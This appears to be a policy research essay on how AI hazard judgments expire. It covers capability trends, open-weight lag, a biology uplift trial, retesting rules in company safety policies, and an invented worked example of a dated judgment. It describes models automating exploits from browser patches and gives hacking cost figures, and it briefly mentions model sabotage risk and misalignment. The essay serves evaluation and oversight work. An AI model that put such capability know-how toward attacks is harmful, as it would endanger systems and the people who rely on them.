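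AI does depend on physical infrastructure, but that infrastructure is growing fast by the standards of weapons programs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months, which means it slightly more than triples each year. By comparison, the number of first-generation centrifuges Iran was running rose by about a fifth in the year after it began to exceed the limits of the 2015 deal. An analyst who updated estimates once a year would stay fairly accurate about the centrifuges, but by the end of the year would underestimate the largest data center's capacity by a factor of three.

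Data centers also limit only the training of new models. Gains that don't depend on a new model, such as those from a better scaffold or more inference-time compute, need no new building. Goemans and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model that beat Google's generally superior Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Running copied weights requires even less infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less, by which time a good gaming computer is enough to run such a model.

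Extra inference still uses chips, so a cloud company might notice a customer who suddenly needs a lot of them. Goemans and colleagues consider this kind of monitoring but doubt that misuse will always need enough computing to stand out. The prices in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* support their doubt. A 100-million-token attempt on a simulated corporate network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Analysts can therefore use construction to anticipate the next frontier model, but it gives them almost no warning of what people will do with existing models.

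### Steps that need hands

Many of the harms people fear most from AI require somebody to obtain physical materials and work with them. The best public evidence on how much this matters is Active Site's laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Of the 77 novices with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent).

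The trial had only nine successes in all, so its estimate of AI's effect is imprecise. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues then pooled the evidence from all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That makes a modest benefit more likely than none and a very large one unlikely.

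The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than the organizers had expected. They had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. At the success rate they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about a third of the time.

Other results favored AI slightly. Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. On one task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Yet over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by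 reading.

The participants never had to join the separate tasks into one project, as a real attacker would. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. More skilled users might have got more out of the same models. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last two weeks, and they had none of the models released since. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate of the risk from frontier models, or as a guide to what AI can do with better tools built around it.

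If the novices were held back by a lack of manual skill, the finding could outlast several generations of models, because better written answers don't improve manual skill. It would no longer hold once something made up for the missing skill, such as software that guides a beginner through each movement or automated laboratory equipment. An assessor who tracked only the scores of new language models could miss such a change.

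Physical steps may also slow down states. Alexander Montgomery, who studied the slow transfer of nuclear know-how, argues that governments may struggle to build AI into their weapons programs, as they did with earlier equipment. Allison and Herzog discuss his argument and disagree, because general-purpose AI is so common that most states already have people who use it well. They compare these people to Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists, who became the core of its military drone operations. The comparison is a good reason to expect states to adopt AI quickly, but a weaker reason to expect them to build a bomb quickly, because a state without fissile material would still have to produce it.

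### Fast but steady

Something can change quickly and still be easy to predict. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen in a straight line at about 14 points a year. In a published analysis, Epoch AI dates the start of the faster growth to April 2024 and puts the rate at about 15 points a year.

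Epoch's figures illustrate how useful such a trend can be. The table extends a line from o1-mini, which scored 136.6 in September 2024, through GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and compares it with every model that set a new record over the following ten months.

| Record-setting model | Released | Score on the line | Epoch's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 152.5 | 150.3 |
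| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.2 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 157.4 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.5 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 160.5 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.4 | 162.5 |

The largest error is just over two points, or less than two months of progress. The best model's score of 150 was out of date within two months, but the estimate that the best score rises by about 15 points a year was still a good guide after ten months. The forecast would therefore have been more useful than the measurement to an official who has to plan ahead.

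The exercise makes the line look a little more accurate than it is. Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results come in, so an analyst in August 2025 would have started from slightly different numbers. The record also stalled in the summer of 2026. By late July the line had reached about 164, but the highest score was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5.

A trend can also change. According to Epoch, the index rose by only about 8 points a year before April 2024. An analyst who extended that trend from GPT-4 Turbo, the record holder that month, would have expected a best score of about 138 in August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150, so the forecast would have been too low by about nine months of progress at the new rate.

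Even a perfect forecast of the index would not predict when AI will acquire a particular dangerous skill. In April 2026 the index was within about a point of the line, and an official who relied on it would have thought the month ordinary. Yet that month Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Harmless skills can also jump this way. On Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, AI scores rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, a far sharper change than the index recorded in any ten months.

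Generous and colleagues describe a more extreme case from biology. In a scientific competition to predict protein shapes, accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14 percent in 1994 to about 32 percent in 2016. At that pace, predictions would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved within a few years. The trend had held for more than two decades, so an analyst would have had good reason to trust it.

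The index is still useful for measuring how out of date evidence is. When the laboratory trial began in June 2025, its participants could use o3, which scores 147. By the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, the best score was 156. The gap of about nine points represents roughly eight months of progress at Epoch's rate. Nobody knows how many points of improvement it would take to change the trial's result.

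### How long the best models stay out of reach

When only a closed model has a dangerous ability, its developer can watch for misuse, block requests and withdraw the model. Those options disappear once a comparable model is free to download. The delay before open-weight models catch up therefore serves as a warning period, which AISI calls "preparation time". Several teams have measured this delay.

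| Source | What it compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general ability | around 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |

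AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the second comparison because it has only a few such networks. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

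CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, described GLM-5.2 less alarmingly. It judged that the model probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two assessments are consistent because GLM-5.2 was only months behind, but hacking ability had improved so much in those months that the difference was large.

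It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. It shortens in AISI's figures, but Epoch's figure for general ability rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. Epoch's May result is also a little puzzling, because it gives the average gap as both four months and 8 points, and at 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. The length of the lag depends on the measure, but every figure in the table is ten months or less.

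If open-weight models trail the best available system by four months, a finding that they lack a capability stays true four months longer. In the earlier worked example, a finding about the best available system stayed true for six months after publication. The same finding about open-weight models would stay true for ten months if the lag held steady. The extra time helps against attackers who can't get past a closed model's safeguards, but not against a thief who steals the model's weights.

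If a closed model has already crossed the threshold, the only time left to respond is the lag before open-weight models catch up. If they followed Claude Mythos Preview with the usual lag, a comparable model would be available for download between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat that jump, so the wait could be longer. But testers had to evaluate Mythos Preview, publish their findings and persuade people to act on them within those same months.

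Older defenses take longer to build. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first submarine in the US Navy's new Columbia class began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. They argue that defense planners used to rely on building defenses at a pace compatible with the scientific progress that might defeat them. Software defenders can move much faster than a shipyard, and some already have access to the best closed models. Four to seven months may be enough for a company that starts at once, but it leaves little time for one that first has to find the money or replace old equipment.

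The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, argues more broadly for patience. It cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, among others, for the view that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and the internet, take years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to absorb them often matters more than its ability to invent them. That is a good reason not to expect AI to transform an army or an economy overnight. It applies much less to a small group with one target, because the group needs AI to work only once and doesn't have to reorganize an industry around it.

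### Weapons programs nobody saw

The idea that analysts can watch a weapons program comes mostly from nuclear weapons, and even there it applies mainly to producing the fissile material. Leaders can change their minds overnight about whether to build a weapon, and a stockpile of fissile material can suddenly shorten the time needed to build one. Biological weapons are even harder to track because they require no uranium ore or enrichment plant, and the buildings can look like those of an ordinary drug company.

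The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons program. It co-sponsored the treaty that banned such weapons, which took effect in 1975, but then expanded its program, partly inside a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American analysts suspected an accident at a military site, and Washington raised the matter publicly in 1980. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found their account plausible.

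British and American intelligence learned how big the program was only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992. Western governments had suspected for years that the Soviets were breaking the treaty, but they badly underestimated the scale for more than fourteen years after the treaty took effect, because they had no equivalent of uranium ore to measure and so no good way to estimate the program's size.

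In some ways this case resembles AI assessment more closely than any nuclear program does. In both, the same work can serve medicine or weapons, outsiders see only ambiguous signs, and one insider may know more than all the outsiders combined. AI may even be easier to observe, since companies advertise their models and sell access to them, while no Soviet institute published a description of what its products could do.

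The Soviet case weakens the claim that analysts can see weapons programs coming much more than it weakens the claim that those programs change slowly. That program took many years to build and employed tens of thousands of people, so an accurate description of it in 1989 would still have been broadly useful a year or two later. An equally well-placed defector from an AI company could describe its best unreleased model perfectly, but the description might be obsolete by the following spring.

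Nuclear inspectors have had similar surprises. Allison and Herzog recall that governments responded to the discovery of Iraq's secret program with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it. Although the protocol came after inspectors had missed Iraq's program, it was still useful because the next secret program would face many of the same physical constraints.

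A weapons program may also end in an event that leaves physical evidence. Air filters revealed the first Soviet nuclear test, though the Modern War Institute notes that some senior American officials refused to believe the result until they saw further intelligence. The institute doubts that anything like those filters will exist for the arrival of superintelligent AI, and expects people to recognize it gradually and late. The same is true of many lesser abilities. If a privately held model becomes good enough to break into a power company, that change leaves no physical evidence for outsiders to collect.

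### Software harms and physical harms

How much the contrast holds depends on how much of the harm is software. Suppose that a harmful project takes D months of work that AI can speed up and P months of physical work that it can't. If AI makes the first part k times faster, and the two parts follow one another, the project takes

T = D/k + P

months. Take a project with 6 months of planning and design and 18 months of physical work. A tenfold speedup of the first part cuts the total from 24 months to 18.6, a saving of less than a quarter, and even infinitely fast AI could not bring it below 18. A project with 24 months of work that is all software would take 2.4 months. (The numbers are invented, and a real project would mix the two kinds of work more untidily.)

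The web browser Firefox is already an example at the software end of the range. Its developers publish repairs to its code before the update reaches users. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn such repairs into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did so for six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. An attacker who did the same would not need a laboratory, rare material or the model developer's permission. Defenders would have only the time between the published repair and the update as warning, so even the four-month lag of open-weight models would not help them.

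A novice who wants to make a biological weapon is near the slow end. Each new model may give the novice better advice, but they still have to obtain materials and do difficult work by hand, and the laboratory trial suggests that advice from 2025 models didn't shorten that work much. A state that wants its first nuclear weapon is slower still if it has to build an enrichment plant, though P can be short if the state already has a large stock of enriched uranium, as Iran does.

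Between these ends, P can change. Equipment that automates laboratory work would turn some of P into D, as would a commercial service that does the work for anyone who pays. An assessor who places a harm at the slow end is therefore also making a judgment about robots, suppliers and skilled labor, and that judgment can go out of date too.

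## How can a hazard judgment be kept current?

Assessors can keep a hazard judgment current by deciding in advance what will trigger a reassessment, such as a date, a stronger model or a new method of attack, and by leaving a safety margin large enough to last until then. Intelligence agencies relied on short updates, reviews of old estimates and regular inspections. AI companies have had written rules for retesting since 2023 but have replaced many of the numbers in them with judgment calls. Most of the rules still handle new models better than new ways of using old ones.

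### How intelligence agencies did it

When part of a National Intelligence Estimate went out of date, American agencies could update it quickly without writing a new one, by sending everyone who had the original a short paper, called a "memorandum to holders", that set out what had changed. But analysts who update one figure may forget others that depend on it, as in July 1948, when the CIA raised its figure for Soviet uranium but kept its predicted date for the first Soviet bomb.

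Someone also has to compare old estimates with what happened, because an update doesn't show whether the analysts' methods work. In 1960 the CIA did a "validity study" of its 1958 estimate of which further countries would seek nuclear weapons. Miller attributes the sharp rise in accuracy by that year to learning from early failures. One review can't account for the whole improvement, but it came soon enough for analysts to use it in their next estimates.

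A post-mortem in January 1961 examined why American agencies had only recently concluded that Israel was secretly building a large reactor near Dimona. Reviewers found that agencies had held relevant reports for some time but had not properly interpreted them or passed them on, a failure that collecting more information would not have fixed.

Nuclear inspectors renew their judgments on a timetable, which the IAEA traditionally bases on how quickly a state could turn each material into a weapon. The agency aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, plutonium in used fuel within three months, and low-enriched uranium within a year. The timetable works only while inspectors have access, which they have lacked at Iran's bombed sites since June 2025.

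### Re-testing by the clock and by computing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, set a similar timetable for AI in September 2023. Anthropic promised to retest its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and at least every three months. Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as more computing power. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the computing power used in training, its effective compute is four times as large.

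The tests also had to be strict enough that a model that passed would still be below the danger threshold after a sixfold increase. Since the next test was due after a fourfold increase, this left a factor of 1.5 for error.

Anthropic dropped the three-month interval and the fixed buffer in October 2024. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late and that some had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. In one domain, the tests had not been designed to establish the buffer. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk. It also found that the three-month timetable had led teams to favor frequent testing over thorough testing, and that nobody could yet say with confidence how large a buffer should be.

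Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied until February 2026, required staff to first check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had fully assessed. A model met this standard if effective compute had grown fourfold, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure their effect.

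Anthropic had to fully assess any notably more capable model, ideally within about a month. Testers had to use versions without safety training and consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have. They also had to informally forecast how much the results would improve before the next round of testing. They left some margin in case a customer fine-tuned the model, or a thief stole it, in the months after the test. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. This default is sensible because a finding that a model is below a threshold, unlike a finding that it has crossed one, can become outdated.

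Anyone who sets an interval between tests also sets the smallest margin that is safe. Suppose that capability doubles every T months, tests start every I months and each round takes L months. The true margin, after allowing for whatever the test missed, must then be at least

2^((I + L)/T).

If the doubling time is four months and testing takes a month, a three-month interval requires a twofold margin and a six-month interval requires a margin of about 3.4-fold. Anthropic therefore needed a larger margin when it doubled its interval, but in the same revision it stopped requiring a specific one.

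### Anthropic's rules since February 2026

Version 3.0 replaced the old triggers with regular reports on all the company's important models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model that is public on its coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers unreleased models used inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

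Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. It must also publish one when it finds that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks, either from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or from automating research. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish.

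Neither situation covers an outsider publishing a better scaffold for an existing model. Its effect would not be reported until the next regular report, and by then readers could be relying on information up to seven months old. If capability doubles every four months, the best systems could improve more than threefold in seven months.

The policy does include something like the CIA's reviews. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss whether the decisions it made between reports to use new models internally still seem reasonable, given what it has learned since. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on the limits of its argument, including the possibility that models' abilities change suddenly with scale.

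Anthropic still mostly assesses itself. It must obtain an outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and omits information a reader would need to judge the conclusions, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one. A review requested by the Trust may stay private. Otherwise, outside review is only a goal. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research center on AI governance, welcomes the reports' transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. There is some outside scrutiny, however. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

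The threshold for automated research recently led to a new kind of judgment. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice its normal rate, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, twice that rate means about 81-fold growth in a year, because two normal years of growth (9 × 9) happen in one.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic warned in documents for its stock market listing that it might be close to this threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging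 Indicators*, points out that the company based this later statement on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Both statements can be true because the later one is a forecast and the earlier one is about a single model.

A threshold that a forecast can trigger gives earlier warning than one that requires a test result, but it depends on the company noticing that progress has sped up. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that, in the same set of filings, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not always recognized such acceleration promptly and might miss it again.

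### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with numerical triggers and later moved towards lists of events. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, combines event triggers with a fixed interval.

| Rules | What triggers a new judgment |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 | effective compute more than doubles, or a major breakthrough in methods |
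| The same, 2025 version | a new frontier model, an unexpectedly large gain from a small update, or a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as access to fine-tuning or the weights |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2024 | effective compute grows sixfold, or three months of progress in fine-tuning |
| The same, 2025 versions | a model reaches an "alert threshold" in early-warning tests, or a new version is materially more capable |
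| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | a material change in the model, its tools, its inference-time compute or its uses, a serious incident, or evidence that undermines the earlier tests; in any case every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions |

Google DeepMind's alert threshold also serves as a safety margin. The company sets it low enough that a model scoring below it in one round of tests should not reach a dangerous level before the next round. If progress speeds up, the company can lower the threshold or test more often.

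The EU's code deals most clearly with capability gains that don't come from the model itself. A company that signs the code must reconsider its report on a model when new tools or more inference-time compute materially change what the model can do. If the company makes such a change itself, it must finish updating the report before offering the changed model to customers. However, the AI Act presumes that a model poses the serious risks covered by the code if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The duty to update could therefore miss a smaller model, even if later improvements made it just as capable.

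New evidence, rather than a timetable, prompted OpenAI's recent judgments on GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI thought the model might have reached its Critical level in cybersecurity. By 1 September, after more evaluations, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework behind these judgments because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it first set out in 2023.

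### What a particular attacker could get from a model

All these rules require testers to decide how hard to try to elicit a model's capabilities. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" rather than looking for the most a model could ever do, because that limit moves whenever someone invents a better method or spends more on computing.

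Testers first describe the attacker's resources. A hobbyist might have $1,000, a month and publicly available scaffolds, while a criminal group might have $50,000 and several skilled programmers. The testers then give themselves at least the same money, time and skill and see what they can achieve. A government can learn little from the result about a stronger attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service, which may also have secret data or equipment. To assess such attackers, Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security agencies, but doubt that the results would apply much beyond the particular assets tested.

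Testers also need to fine-tune the model for the harmful task if the attacker could. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one for biology and hacking to imitate an attacker, and reported that even this version did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level. Such a test covers only the fine-tuning methods the developer knew at the time.

A finding of this kind goes out of date even if the attacker's budget doesn't change, because the same money buys more each year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of AI performance typically falls about tenfold in a year. Ten times as many tokens is 3.3 doublings, and in AISI's example each doubling raised the success rate on hacking tasks by a little over 5 percentage points. At that rate, the hobbyist's success rate would rise by about 18 points in a year without any advance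 at the frontier. The calculation is rough, but it shows why testers should state and date the attacker's budget in dollars as well as tokens.

Goemans and colleagues concede that even this standard may fail, because a developer can't anticipate everything that outsiders will build. But the standard makes failures easier to interpret. If a group with $50,000 succeeds where testers with the same resources failed, the testers know that their methods were too weak or that better ones have appeared since.

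### Watching for new methods and warning signs

After release, a developer can watch for events that would change its judgment. Goemans and colleagues suggest following code-sharing sites, research papers, social media and public leaderboards for AI agents, and re-testing released models when somebody finds a new way to improve them. This would catch the scaffold that Anthropic's two off-cycle triggers miss, but not a method that an attacker keeps secret, so developers also need to share information about attacks and monitor how customers use their models. Goemans and colleagues argue that a company that builds a product much more capable than the model inside it should share responsibility for testing.

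Developers can also name a warning sign in advance and say what they will do when it appears. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic treated the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours as a sign that a model might be approaching its thresholds for automated research. If a model lacked that ability, the company could rule out the more serious thresholds without testing for them directly. Once a model could do these tasks, Anthropic would begin the full tests and aim to have stronger security in place.

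This worked well while models were below the warning sign. METR later put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, beyond the top of that range. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the lower research threshold, but said that ruling out that threshold with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it liked. It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A developer needs to choose the next warning sign before models pass the current one.

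After a warning sign appears, forecasts can give some indication of how close the danger is. Goemans and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind are investing in forecasting, but that it can't yet be the basis for a safety decision. Using a forecast to schedule a test earlier is safer than using it to justify skipping one.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers usually see a model for a few weeks before release. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. METR was already working inside Anthropic.

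Evaluators who stay inside a company can see unreleased models, failed tests and changes of plan, so they can notice that a judgment is out of date before the company publishes anything. This addresses the problem reviewers found in the Israeli case, where evidence existed but did not reach the people making the judgment.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called in December for laws that would give such evaluators access similar to employees'. He also proposed that companies assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. The first judgment would then come months before a model exists instead of weeks before its release.

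So far the companies have decided what evaluators may see and publish, as when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. Evaluators who depend on a company for access may also hesitate to criticize it. Anthropic tries to limit this reluctance in outside reviews of its Risk Reports by excluding organizations with a financial interest in the company and letting reviewers publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information.

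### An example of a dated judgment

The claim "Our model gives no serious help to attackers" has no expiry date, and readers can't tell what would make it false. The table shows how testers could write a similar finding so that others can check it and know when to stop relying on it. The model and numbers in the table are invented.

| Part of the judgment | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Heron, weights saved on 3 November 2026 |
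| Actor | five skilled criminals with $50,000 and three months |
| Harm | shutting down a hospital network that installs security updates within 30 days |
| Version tested | refusals removed, fine-tuned on hacking exercises |
| Scaffold | a named public scaffold, version 4.2, with standard hacking tools |
| Token budget | 100 million per attempt, 50 attempts at each of 30 tasks |
| Result | time horizon of 10 hours, against a danger threshold of 80 |
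| Margin | 8 as measured, 4 after allowing for ability the test missed |
| Confidence | 85 percent that the group could not succeed on the test date |
| Test date | 10 November 2026 |
| Expiry date | 10 May 2027 |

To set the expiry date, the testers guess that better scaffolds and other methods will double what people can get from this checkpoint every six months. At that rate, the fourfold margin would last a year. Because the rate is so uncertain, they allow only six months.

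Some events end the judgment early:

- The developer changes the weights, even if the product keeps its name.
- Someone steals or publishes the weights, so that many more people can start improving the model.
- A similar group uses the model to shut down a hospital that installs its updates on time.
- Prices fall so far that $50,000 buys four times as many tokens as on the test date.

A smaller change would make the judgment expire sooner without ending it immediately. Suppose that on 10 January somebody publishes a scaffold that triples Heron's time horizon. The true margin falls from 4 to about 1.3, which would last two and a half months at the assumed rate. Half of that is a little over five weeks, so the testers move the expiry date to mid-February. This may count part of the gain twice, since their original allowance was meant to cover methods they had missed, but double counting would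 only make the expiry date earlier than necessary.

If nobody renews the judgment by the expiry date, the developer treats Heron as if it had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic's older policy required when the company could not show that a model was below it. The testers also retest the November checkpoint with the best methods they have by then. If the new methods reach the threshold, the testers check whether the criminals could have used them in November. The answer shows whether the original finding was wrong or was right at the time and later became outdated, and it allows somebody to score the 85 percent estimate.

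### What updating costs

In the example, the testers make 1,500 attempts, each using 100 million tokens. At $85 per attempt, the price AISI gave for Claude Opus 4.5, the computing costs about $127,500, more than twice the criminals' budget. The testers would pay this again for every checkpoint and every renewal, and somebody also has to build the scaffold, read the results and look for cheating. It would be cheaper to repeat a few sensitive tasks often and run the full set only if those scores change.

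Monitoring can require far more resources. OpenAI's new system adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In December, Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards work, Mathur reported. Only some of that work helps keep hazard judgments current, but all of it draws on the same specialists.

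Frequent updates can also become routine. Days before the first Soviet nuclear test, CIA analysts renewed their estimate of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb without reconsidering the reasoning behind it. Anthropic had a similar but milder problem with its three-month timetable. One remedy is to have different people try to overturn the finding at each renewal, using at least one method the previous testers did not use.

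Changes to the rules make old and new judgments harder to compare. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026 and revised its threshold for automated research in two of them. It made the first change because readers had found the wording ambiguous, and the second because it decided that the new wording did not capture what it meant. But if a company reports that its models are below a threshold in March and again in August, readers need to know whether the threshold stayed the same.

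A trigger tied only to training compute is easy to check but misses most changes made after release. Suppose a company must re-test a model when its total training compute reaches four times the original amount. If each fine-tuning run used 0.1 percent of the original compute, as in the Toolformer experiment, the company could do 3,000 runs before it had to test again. A better scaffold or a larger token budget would never trigger a test, because neither uses training compute.
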